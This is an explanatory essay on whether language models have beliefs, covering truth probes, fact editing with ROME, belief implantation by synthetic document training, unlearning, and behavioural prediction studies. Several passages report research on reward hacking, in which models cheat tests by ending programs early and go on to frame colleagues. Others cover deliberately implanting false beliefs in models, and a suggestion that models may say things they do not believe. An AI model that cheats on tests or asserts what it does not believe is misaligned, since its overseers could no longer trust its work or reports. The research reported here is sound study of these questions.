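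The researchers then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The probe still separated right from wrong answers to the general questions, but its classifications reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). Measured against the researchers' labels, the model's accuracy on these questions fell from 86 to 36 per cent. In another conversation, which ended with the chatbot describing itself as a god, accuracy on the relevant questions fell from 78 per cent to zero. When two chatbots argued for and against their own consciousness, the direction switched back and forth as the model changed sides. It changed much less after the model told a clearly fictional story.

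Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and that its beliefs need not have changed. The argument between the two chatbots supports this interpretation, since a debater who is told to switch sides does not change her mind each time she switches. But if they are right, then at least on these topics, a probe trained with some care to find what the model takes to be true was finding what its current role requires. A version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights showed little of the change.

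### Whether they steer answers

There is weaker evidence that language models use information about truth than that their activations contain it. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, while the most general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. They suggest that a probe may build the general direction by combining several specific ones, and that the network uses only the specific ones.

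*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives stronger evidence for a direction related to the correctness of answers. Steering a model along this direction changed its output, and erasing it also had an effect. Swapping activations between correct and incorrect examples worked best when the swap covered only one to five of the thousands of dimensions.

Results for agents are less encouraging. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that researchers could easily read a state connected with what an agent was about to do. But pushing that state towards a different action produced that action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as pushing it in a random direction. The state may still matter to the agent's choice, because the researchers tried only certain layers and directions.

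*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model having information that it does not use. Probes could detect almost perfectly whether negated statements were true in every model Laubrock tested. Yet several models trained only to continue text gave poor answers about the same statements. Further training on conversations fixed this.

Laubrock traced such changes by copying activations between versions of a model. For one model, Apertus, he measured how well it could tell German texts by people from texts by AI, on a scale where 0 is guessing. The further training lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.04. Laubrock then ran the trained version and, at the sixteenth of its 32 layers, replaced some of its activations with those of the original. Replacing the activations for the text itself left the score near zero, at −0.11, while replacing those for the question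 that followed the text raised it to 0.41. By that layer, the training had changed how the model took up information from the text when processing the question. For negated statements, too, the improvement by the middle of the network came mainly from replacing the activations after the statement, although in lower layers replacing those for the statement itself also helped.

A model can contain the information that a statement is true before training disposes it to say so. A representationalist who thinks a state must play the role of a belief to count as one should agree with a dispositionalist that the model does not fully believe the statement before that training, however accurately a probe can detect the information.

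### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to go well beyond truth directions. He proposes "propositional interpretability", which would explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. Its central task is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes, such as its goals, its judgements and the probabilities it assigns to propositions. Millière and Buckner describe this as a middle path, because Chalmers speaks of "generalized" attitudes, which need not have every feature of human belief and desire.

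A log of the attitudes of an agent that books travel might include the entries "believes that the last train leaves at 11:45", "wants the user to reach Oxford tonight" and "thinks it 80 per cent likely that the train will be late". A truth probe could not produce any of these entries, because it only tests whether the model marks a given sentence as true. A method for producing the log would have to find the relevant propositions without a list, and distinguish a belief that the train will be late from a fear or a supposition that it will be. It would also have to be selective, because the agent has endless tacit beliefs, such as that the solar system has fewer than 100 planets, fewer than 101, and so on.

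### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current probes cannot distinguish believing something from accepting it. In the sense they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman, accepting a proposition means treating it as a sufficient basis for action, whether or not one believes it. The host of a garden party may think rain is unlikely but order a marquee and plan as if rain were certain, because a soaking would ruin the party. If only her sister were coming, she would stop planning for rain because less would be at stake. Her belief about the rain should stay the same if the forecast does, since belief should depend on the evidence.

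Her acceptance guides what she does, fits with her other plans, and could concern any subject. Many things people accept are also true. A representation of what a model merely accepts could therefore meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to watch how a system behaves while they vary both the stakes and the evidence.

This is a good objection to training a probe in one setting and calling its output the model's beliefs, but not to probes in general, because a researcher could also read a probe while varying the stakes and the evidence. If the reading for "the train will be late" rose whenever being late would have worse consequences, while the timetable and the weather stayed the same, the probe would be detecting something more like acceptance. Lampinen and colleagues came close to such an experiment when they had the model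 argue both sides. The reading changed with the model's role, though neither chatbot had presented new evidence about what the model was, so on that topic the probe seems to have detected acceptance.

But stakes and evidence will not always give a clear answer. Friedman and Duede note that on views like Elga and Rayo's, the information people act on also varies with the task. Ben believed that the bridge was closed when he complained to his wife, but not when he was driving half asleep. If a model's reading changes between two tasks, the model may have fragmented beliefs instead of acceptances. Telling these apart would require many tasks and some way of predicting which of them should change the reading.

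### One marker for every statement

Even a truth direction that met all four conditions and did not depend on what was at stake would not be the belief that Paris is in France. The direction is the same for claims about Paris as for claims about Rome, and the activations along it exist only while the model is processing a text. It is more like the tick a teacher puts beside a correct answer, which is the same whatever the answer says and does not contain her knowledge of geography.

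A truth direction therefore fails the test that each proposition have its own lasting state, which a network could lose while keeping the others. Removing the direction would remove the mark from every statement at once. The few dimensions in *The Confidence Manifold* could mark the answer the model is considering as true or false, but they could hardly hold a separate entry for each fact it can recall. In Fodor's terms, a truth direction is more like the belief box than like any sentence in it.

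A probe classifying a statement as true also doesn't show that the model had stored that statement. A good probe would presumably classify "There are no kangaroos on Jupiter" as true even if no text in the model's training had mentioned this. The network could compute that the sentence is true while processing it, just as Sperber's believer would agree at once if asked.

Within a single conversation, though, marked statements might act separately. Suppose a model reads that the hotel is closed and, a few lines later, that the train is out of service, and then says that the butler is lying. It computes different activations for the two sentences, so an experimenter could change the mark on the one about the hotel, leave the other alone, and see whether this affected how the model reached its conclusion. That would be a fair version of the question about Inspector Clouseau, but it would concern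 two thoughts the model had just taken from a text. The model's ability to mark "Paris is in France" as true across conversations must lie in its weights, because a new conversation starts without any of the old activations.

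## Changing one belief in a language model without changing others

Researchers can change a language model's weights as well as its activations. If a model stores each fact separately in its weights, researchers should be able to change one fact without changing the others, and the change should affect the model's outputs wherever that fact is relevant. Ramsey and colleagues could only compare Network A with a second network trained on one more proposition. Researchers can now edit a single trained model and test it before and after the edit.

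### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. Each of its layers has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward module, which transforms the activations at each token separately.

Causal tracing tests which activations carry information a model needs to recall a fact. It first records all the model's activations as the model predicts "Seattle" after the words "The Space Needle is in downtown". It then runs the sentence again with random noise added to the input for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. Finally, it repeats the noisy run but restores the recorded activations at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations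 carry information the model needs. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at the fifteenth layer, for the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers work rather like an address book. A pattern of activations for the subject, the key **k**, goes in, and a pattern carrying facts about that subject comes out. A matrix of weights *W* turns one into the other. To move the Eiffel Tower, their method, called ROME, finds an output **v** that makes the model answer "Rome" and replaces *W* with

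*W*′ = *W* + (**v** − *W***k**)**u**ᵀ, where **u** = *C*⁻¹**k** / (**k**ᵀ*C*⁻¹**k**).

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Because **u** · **k** = 1, the new matrix maps the tower's key to exactly **v**. For another subject with key **q**, the output changes by (**v** − *W***k**) multiplied by **u** · **q**. The Louvre's output therefore stays the same if its **u** · **q** is 0, and shifts by 30 per cent of the tower's change if it is 0.3.

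An edit of this kind changes nearly every number in the matrix, and the model uses those same numbers for other subjects. The edit can still affect what the model says about one subject almost alone, as long as the subjects' keys are different enough. Ramsey and colleagues had admitted that their argument would be in trouble if a network stored its propositions separately in an unnoticed way like this. But the separation is a matter of degree, because keys can overlap.

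Meng and colleagues report on their project page that, after the edit, GPT-J (a model with 6 billion weights) gave directions from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower as if the tower were in Rome, and suggested places in Rome when asked what was nearby. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post about the method's limitations, quotes an edited model that puts the tower opposite St Peter's Basilica.

Meng and colleagues also tested ROME on GPT-J with 2,000 false facts. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9 per cent of cases, and in 99.1 per cent when the question was reworded. For similar subjects, where the old answer was still correct, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent before the edit. Training the model on the new statement worked just as well for the new answer, but the score on similar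 subjects fell to 10.3 per cent. Changing one fact alone is therefore not trivial, but ROME came fairly close.

ROME changes something narrower than a belief. Meng and colleagues report that editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. A person who gave up one of these claims would give up the other, and in a semantic network one deletion would remove both. ROME seems to alter an association from a name to an answer, which the model can have without the reverse association.

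### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Meng and colleagues found that their edits worked best in roughly the layers where tracing had located facts on average, and took this as support for their account. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the match held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, and many seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers that editing methods usually change (4 to 9). If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where that fact is stored.

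Hase and colleagues found that edits were not more successful at the layer where tracing had located a fact. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there, and at most layers there was hardly any relationship. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. The researchers then tried erasing and strengthening facts, for which location ought to matter more, but tracing still explained at most about 3 per cent more of the variation.

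They suggest that a model builds up information layer by layer, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit shows that a model can gain a new answer about one subject and keep most of its other answers. Because the edit may only override the old fact, it does not show that the fact was stored in the edited weights or that it has been erased.

### What else should change

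Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing a fact in a language model also updates the facts that follow from it. One of their example edits adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince.

| What the test examines | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe |
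| Combining the edit with facts about Carminowe | Include his profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Combining the edit with facts about Prince | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Other names | Give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" |
| Earlier answers to the same question | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling |
| Unrelated facts | Still name the right mother |

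The scores cover only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, methods that edit the weights averaged between 38 and 66 per cent. The edits nearly always held when the subject was called by another name, but they were much less reliable on the other kinds of question. After editing with ROME, GPT-J drew the right logical consequences 54 per cent of the time for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent of the time for popular ones. Putting "Imagine that…" and the new fact before the question, without editing the weights, worked better, by 29 percentage points in one model. That model could evidently draw many of the inferences when the prompt contained the fact, so an inability to reason does not fully explain its failures after an edit.

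We would expect some of these failures if facts are stored separately. If a model has stored Carminowe's siblings as a separate fact, changing the entry for Prince leaves that fact out of date. People also fail to update everything at once, like the participants who remembered that the closet had been empty but still blamed the paint for the fire. Failures on questions that combine facts are stronger evidence against a change of belief, because the model has to use the new fact as a premise. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 answered only about 38 per cent of these questions correctly. A state that produces the right answer to one question but rarely serves as a premise does not play the causal role of a belief.

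It is also often unclear what the right answers would be after an edit. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, somebody may have moved it, or Gustave Eiffel may have built it there. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which could mean that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. If the moon is made of cheese, perhaps the Apollo astronauts brought some back and told the public it was rock. In terms of Lewis's stack of maps, an edit removes every map that shows the tower in Paris but doesn't determine which maps should replace them. Edits also come without a source, whereas a person who hears something surprising considers who said it. Even learning that a newly discovered animal has a backbone should affect how likely one thinks it is to be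 venomous, and experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

Hase and colleagues trained a small model on 100,000 facts about an invented world. The facts had known statistical links, such as one between where people studied and what work they did, so they could calculate how an ideal reasoner would respond to each edit. The model always gave the edited fact, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when a person's new university should have changed the model's answer about her occupation, it gave the right new answer only 1 per cent of the time. The model had only 83 million weights, and even before the edits it did not treat "not" and "or" consistently, so a more capable model might have done better.

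Some edits may not change what a model takes to be true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) compares edits and questions with their negations. Suppose an edit is meant to teach a model that someone speaks English. The model should not then answer "English" when asked which language he does *not* speak, but models edited this way often do. The edits seem to link the person's name to the word "English" whether or not the sentence says he speaks it.

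### Implanting a fact by training

Another method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on thousands of documents written as if the new belief were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to try to make Llama 3.3 70B believe, among other things, that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For the cake belief, they had another model write 40,000 such documents, including textbook passages and news articles, and trained Llama on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME.

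They measured the depth of a belief in three ways. To see how far it generalised, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To see whether it held up when challenged, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked for its real opinion, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model's activations for the claim resembled those for facts it had already learned.

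AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false claim in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on documents usually used the claim and kept it when challenged. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens made little difference to the beliefs implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers. Older kinds of edit can fare worse in reasoning models. *CRANE* (2026) reports that reasoning models that handle both images and text may reason about the contradiction instead of accepting the edit, and that methods that change the weights enough to generalise can break the format of their reasoning.

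Document training worked least well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Like the bushfire commanders, the model drew on different information for different tasks.

The evidence from the probes is mixed. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true, but it did the same for claims that were only in a prompt, which the model readily abandoned. For a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model. They trained probes on these and on 20 facts they had not implanted, leaving out one fact each time and testing the probe on it. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only the more plausible ones, such as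 false reports of events after the model's original training data ended. But the probes may have detected a trace of the synthetic documents' wording, which expressed surprise unusually often, rather than disbelief.

Training on documents can also change beliefs that the documents never mention. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing an odd habit for it to acquire, such as promoting itself. Afterwards, the model gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. The documents had presented invented companies and people as real, and the model apparently generalised from them to Harry Potter.

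Much of this damage comes from the method, not the new belief. Nutter and colleagues also trained an earlier version of the model that had not yet learned to behave as an assistant, then added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant. The probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real then rose only to 25 per cent. When they implanted five false facts this way, the model believed them slightly less strongly (82 against 93 on a scale of 100), but the increase in its belief in unrelated, made-up things was 73 per cent smaller. This would not have been possible if believing the false facts required those other changes.

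### Forgetting one fact

Henry forgot where his car keys were, rather than replacing a true belief about them with a false one. The closest equivalent for a language model is unlearning, an attempt to remove a fact after training. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if the model can still deduce the fact from others it retains. For instance, a model that can no longer name a boy's father may still retain the facts that his mother is Camila Flores and that her husband is Xavier Ross. Deep unlearning also removes enough of the related facts to block such deductions. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that models can often recover an unlearned fact by reasoning from related ones, and that removing the supporting facts too makes the forgetting much deeper while keeping the model useful.

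Superficial unlearning doesn't protect the family's privacy, because the removed fact can still be deduced from others the model retains. But it is some evidence that beliefs are discrete. Henry might forget where his keys are but remember putting them down with the milk, and putting the milk in the refrigerator. He could then work out where the keys are, but he would still have forgotten only one thing. Deep unlearning is weaker evidence that beliefs are discrete, because it removes several facts to get rid of one.

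A model that stops giving an answer may not have lost the fact. A person might be unable to recall a name and still pick it out of a list. Researchers could check this by making a model unlearn a hundred unrelated facts and then teaching it ten of them again. If the model could then also answer correctly about many of the other ninety, it had still been storing them.

### Separate storage or a good imitation

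Changing one fact in a model often doesn't cause widespread damage. This is some evidence that models store facts separately, because the damage should be widespread if everything a model knew depended on everything else. But editing methods are also designed to prevent damage. ROME uses *C* to disturb other subjects as little as possible, and Slocum and colleagues added web pages to the training data partly because the model otherwise brought up its new belief in unrelated conversations. With enough weights and examples, training can probably change one group of answers and spare the rest, even if the facts share all their storage. Henry's case is different because nothing was protecting his other memories while he slept.

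Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that a model can treat a false fact as true with no change to its weights for that particular fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about some ten thousand false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked place in the prompt before each document. When they then put new false facts in that place, the trained model acted on them without mentioning the prompt in 86 per cent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. The trained model would use a false fact to debug code, cite invented authorities for it, and dismiss the truth as outdated.

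Its activations also showed little sign that it was treating the claim as false. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates activations in the middle layers into words, and looked for words such as "false" and "wrong". These were prominent when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, but not when the trained model did. The imitation was imperfect, since the trained model abandoned the claim more easily when challenged than models trained on one fact each. Still, neither its behaviour on related tasks nor this method would reveal that its weights contained nothing about the fact.

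The fact is stored separately, in the prompt. Deleting the sentence that states it makes the model lose that belief and no other, which is as neat a case of forgetting as Henry's. But the belief is discrete only because somebody typed it as a separate sentence, which is no evidence that the model stores what it learned in training the same way.

An implanted belief can also pass the tests of depth but fail to guide what the model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets full marks by cheating, for instance by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in other ways, such as framing a colleague for misconduct. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to implant that belief beforehand with about 56,000 documents.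 The model expressed the belief, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents.

Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical opinions did influence later learning in the intended way. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add a new association but struggles to override an old one. If so, the model kept its old association between cheating and misconduct even after it acquired new opinions. This is weaker evidence about beliefs about cakes or towers, because what it means to approve of cheating is much less definite. Habits can also change people in ways one would not predict from their opinions.

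A better test of separate storage would start with a fact that the model learned in its original training, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Researchers would use one set of questions to find the weights that seem to hold the fact, then remove the fact's contribution to them without adjusting anything to protect other facts. They would then test the model with new questions. If the fact is stored separately, the model should no longer be able to name Australia's capital, say which country Canberra is the capital of, or draw conclusions that depend on the fact, unless it can reach those conclusions another way. If the storage is shared, the model should also start making mistakes about subjects unrelated to Australia.

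An informative test would be to remove two facts and then restore only the one removed first. If the model stores the facts separately, that fact should return in full and the other should stay lost. Simply putting the old weights back would prove nothing, because that always restores the old model. ROME's formula suggests that restoring one fact alone will work better for some pairs than for others, because the keys of some subjects overlap more.

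Even if a model had passed, the result would have shown only that it can lose one belief at a time, as Henry did. To test for what happens in Clouseau's case, researchers would also have to trace or alter the model's activations while it draws a conclusion that either of two stored facts could support.

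## Predicting language models from the beliefs ascribed to them

A doctor who uses a language model to choose patients for kidney tests needs to know whether a model that puts a patient's risk at 20 per cent will also recommend testing him, and whether it will still do so if she words the question differently. She does not need to know whether the model stores its facts separately. Interpretationists hold that a model has beliefs if it is reliably predictable in this way. Smolin and Wilder devised a test of how far a model's behaviour can be predicted from the beliefs ascribed to it.

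### One number behind sixteen answers

They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three settings. In the medical setting, the models read patient profiles from a US health survey and judged whether each patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second setting, the cases came from games of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the models judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, the models read descriptions of social science experiments and forecast which of two groups would give the higher average response.

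Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice of range. One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions with stated stakes, which Smolin and Wilder expressed in three equivalent ways. Someone who cared only about the average result would make the same decision across each row of this table.

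| Act if the probability is at least | Accept a bet that | Decide when a missed case costs |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | wins 2 points or loses 1 | 2 times as much as a false alarm |
| 20% | wins 4 points or loses 1 | 4 times as much |
| 10% | wins 9 points or loses 1 | 9 times as much |
| 5% | wins 19 points or loses 1 | 19 times as much |

Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind a model's 16 answers about a case. They read it as the degree to which the model believes, for instance, that the patient has kidney disease. For each yes-or-no decision, they use the formula

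logit Pr(action) = *a* + *b* logit(*z*).

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so it is 0 for a probability of one half and negative for anything lower. The researchers estimate *a* and *b* separately for each prompt, and require *b* to be positive so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Suppose *a* is 4.4 and *b* is 2 for the bet that wins 9 points. If *z* is 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4 and the logit is about −1.39. The right-hand side is then about 1.6, so the model has an 84 per cent chance of accepting the bet. The chance falls to 50 per cent if *z* is 0.1 and to 18 per cent if *z* is 0.05. If *b* were much larger and the chance were still 50 per cent at a *z* of 0.1, the model would almost always accept the bet when *z* was above 0.1 and decline it when *z* was below.

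Decisions alone could not determine the scale of *z*, for the same reason that the café owner's bets did not show how likely she thought rain was. Smolin and Wilder therefore assume that the probability a model states equals *z* on average. If a model exaggerated every probability in a regular way, *z* would be exaggerated too, and the estimates of *a* and *b* would change to compensate.

After estimating the formula on one set of cases, the researchers tested it on new ones. They inferred *z* from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95, which means that if a model gave different answers about two patients, the prediction usually put them in the right order (guessing would score 0.5).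 The predictions also explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. They were much worse for weak models and broadly improved with the models' general ability.

The formula is very simple, so its flexibility is unlikely to explain how a single number can fit many answers. Adding a second hidden number, or replacing the straight line with a curve, made almost no difference to the predictions. However, the researchers left out every case in which a model failed to give all 16 answers in the required format. This removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, possibly including some of its most erratic behaviour, but hardly any cases for the strongest models.

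### New questions and new settings

An observer who has seen a model accept and decline many bets may simply have learned its betting habits. To rule this out, Smolin and Wilder used a version of the formula that takes the threshold from the prompt instead of estimating it. They fitted this version to two of the three ways of stating the stakes and predicted decisions under the third. They also predicted decisions in a setting they had left out of the fitting, and then in cases where both the setting and the way of stating the stakes were new. Predictions for the most capable models still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but those for weaker models became considerably worse.

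These results matter more than the original predictions. If we know that someone believes it will rain, we can predict what she will do about a picnic, even if we have only seen her with umbrellas. The strong models were predictable in a similar way, though only across three kinds of problem.

Asking a strong model for a probability is also a good way to measure *z*. For the best models, that one answer gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive success achieved with all the other answers together. Weak models' stated probabilities were much worse measures of it. Weak models also responded differently to equivalent problems, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same risk when it was described differently. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion. The effect had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose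 thresholds they compared in detail.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether *z* stays the same for a case or changes with the model's reasoning about it. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each of 30 cases per setting five times without committing to a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped predict those given after another, but answers given after the same reasoning usually predicted each other better. So the models changed their degree of belief as they reasoned, and random differences in the reasoning could lead them to different conclusions.

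### When words and choices disagree

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tests whether models leave information out of the probabilities they state. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 per cent chance of having a disease and recommends treatment for half of them. If 40 of those recommended for treatment have the disease, but only 20 of the others do, the model's choices contain information that the stated probability lacks. An agent whose stated probabilities and choices were both random would show no such gap, so Yamin and colleagues also require that the agent's choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

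They do not need to know what the model is trying to achieve, as long as its preferences depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill. Without that restriction, one could explain any decision by supposing that the model preferred to treat that particular patient. In four medical settings, models from several families knew more than they stated, but the difference was small for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder found something similar with a related test on *z*.

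Forecasts can also conflict with one another. Suppose someone thinks a share has a 60 per cent chance of rising and a 45 per cent chance of not rising. A bookmaker can sell her a bet on each outcome, for 0.60 and 0.45 euros, with each bet paying 1 euro if it wins. He collects 1.05 euros and pays out 1 euro whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about shares for this kind of inconsistency. On average, the forecasts allowed a sure profit of about 0.2 per cent of the money staked, and the profit reached 1 per cent in only 6 of 100 cases. The inconsistency varied in size among the 15 models tested. Inconsistency as small as GPT-OSS-120B's would rarely mislead anyone who used the forecasts to predict what a model would do.

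*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports a more serious disagreement in a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The model had to find its way through a maze written out as text, collecting a key to open a door. In three of its failures, it chose to move in a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the wall was there. The researchers also estimated from its moves how much it valued each position. These estimates predicted only 45 per cent of new moves when the model could reason first, and 29 per cent when it had to move at once. Guessing among the four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time.

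Some of this failure may come from the method, which used a simple formula and looked only one move ahead. But reasoning also brought the model's moves closer to the best moves given its estimated beliefs and values. Smolin and Wilder always prompted models to reason before answering, so their results may not apply to models that answer immediately.

Another way to test a belief ascription is to give a model the belief and see whether it then behaves as predicted. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) did this with three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B). The beliefs persisted when the models took on different roles. As predicted, models trained to think themselves worthless were less likely to mention their own needs than models trained to think themselves worthy, by 12 to 15 percentage points in most comparisons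 and about 7 in Gemma. Other predictions failed. Negative beliefs of any kind affected the models' confidence and their persistence with hard problems, which suggests a general change of tone more than the effect of a particular belief. Models with positive beliefs were also more willing to accept an unfair division, although the theory predicted they would be less willing.

### Testing behaviour across settings

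Friedman and Duede, who doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, want researchers to start with behaviour. They compare looking for beliefs inside a network to studying an ostrich feather on its own, which would never suggest that birds can fly. They propose varying a model's training and standing instructions, the wording and purpose of prompts, the tools it can use, and what is already in the conversation. A good test should be severe in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that a model without the ability being tested would almost certainly fail.

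Friedman and Duede give an example from Jiayi Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the question or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede are right that one can report this result without saying that the models believed anything, but describing it in terms of belief also suggests what to test next, such as whether the same models would now order different packaging.

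Smolin and Wilder's test is fairly severe, because weak models did badly on it. It also helps distinguish belief from acceptance. The garden-party host planned for rain only when a lot depended on it. If the models had treated a patient as more likely to be ill whenever missing the illness carried a larger penalty, one value of *z* should not have predicted their decisions so well at every level of the stakes. The strong models therefore behaved more like believers than like the host. But the stakes were imaginary points, and the prompts varied little else on Friedman and Duede's list. The tests did not include long conversations, tools or attempts at persuasion.

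### What successful prediction leaves open

On these tasks, the strongest models come close to meeting the interpretationist's standard for belief. An observer can ascribe a single degree of belief to a model and use it to predict both what the model will say and what it will choose, even in response to a new kind of question.

A representationalist still has good reason to doubt that the models believe anything. Every prompt about a patient contained his whole profile, so a model could compute each answer from his age, blood pressure and other details. Its answers would agree because it had processed the same information in similar ways, and *z* might exist only in the researchers' formula. Block's lookup-table machine could produce the same answers without any state that represents the patient's illness. The test also covered only one proposition per case, so it could not show whether a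 model can lose one belief and keep the others.

A model's written reasoning is a more promising place to look for a state that causes its answers. Smolin and Wilder found that answers depended partly on the reasoning that preceded them. When researchers moved the reasoning from one decision in the maze to another, the model's choice tended to follow the transplanted reasoning. That reasoning is a cause that people can read and replace. But it usually mentions many things, and replacing all of it does not show which sentence mattered.

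Goldstein and Levinstein treat inner representations and dispositions to act as separate requirements, and find the evidence for representations much stronger. They argue that language models have internal states that carry information about the world, affect what the models do, take part in sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process, namely training. One of their main examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The network also played equally well after an opening move left out of its training, so it had not just memorised games.

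Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. Coding agents make plans, test their work and try something else when a plan fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But a user supplies the goal, and many agents start each session without memories of the last. They think the most serious difficulty is that a small change in a prompt can lead a model to behave quite differently. They suggest that the model may have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and may sometimes pursue it by saying things it does not believe. This is possible, but one can explain away any inconsistency by adding a hidden aim afterwards, so the proposal needs evidence, obtained before the model acts, of what the aim is.

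They conclude that the evidence remains inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the worry about prompts, since the strongest models answered consistently when the researchers reworded a problem. The results are weaker evidence that models have stable goals, because the prompts specified the goal in most of the decisions.

### How much to ascribe

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are much less cautious. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT can know, believe, want and wonder about things. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue directly from what models can do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, without first deciding what belief requires. People who answer a question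 about trains normally draw on beliefs about trains, so on this argument we can say the same of ChatGPT when it answers one.

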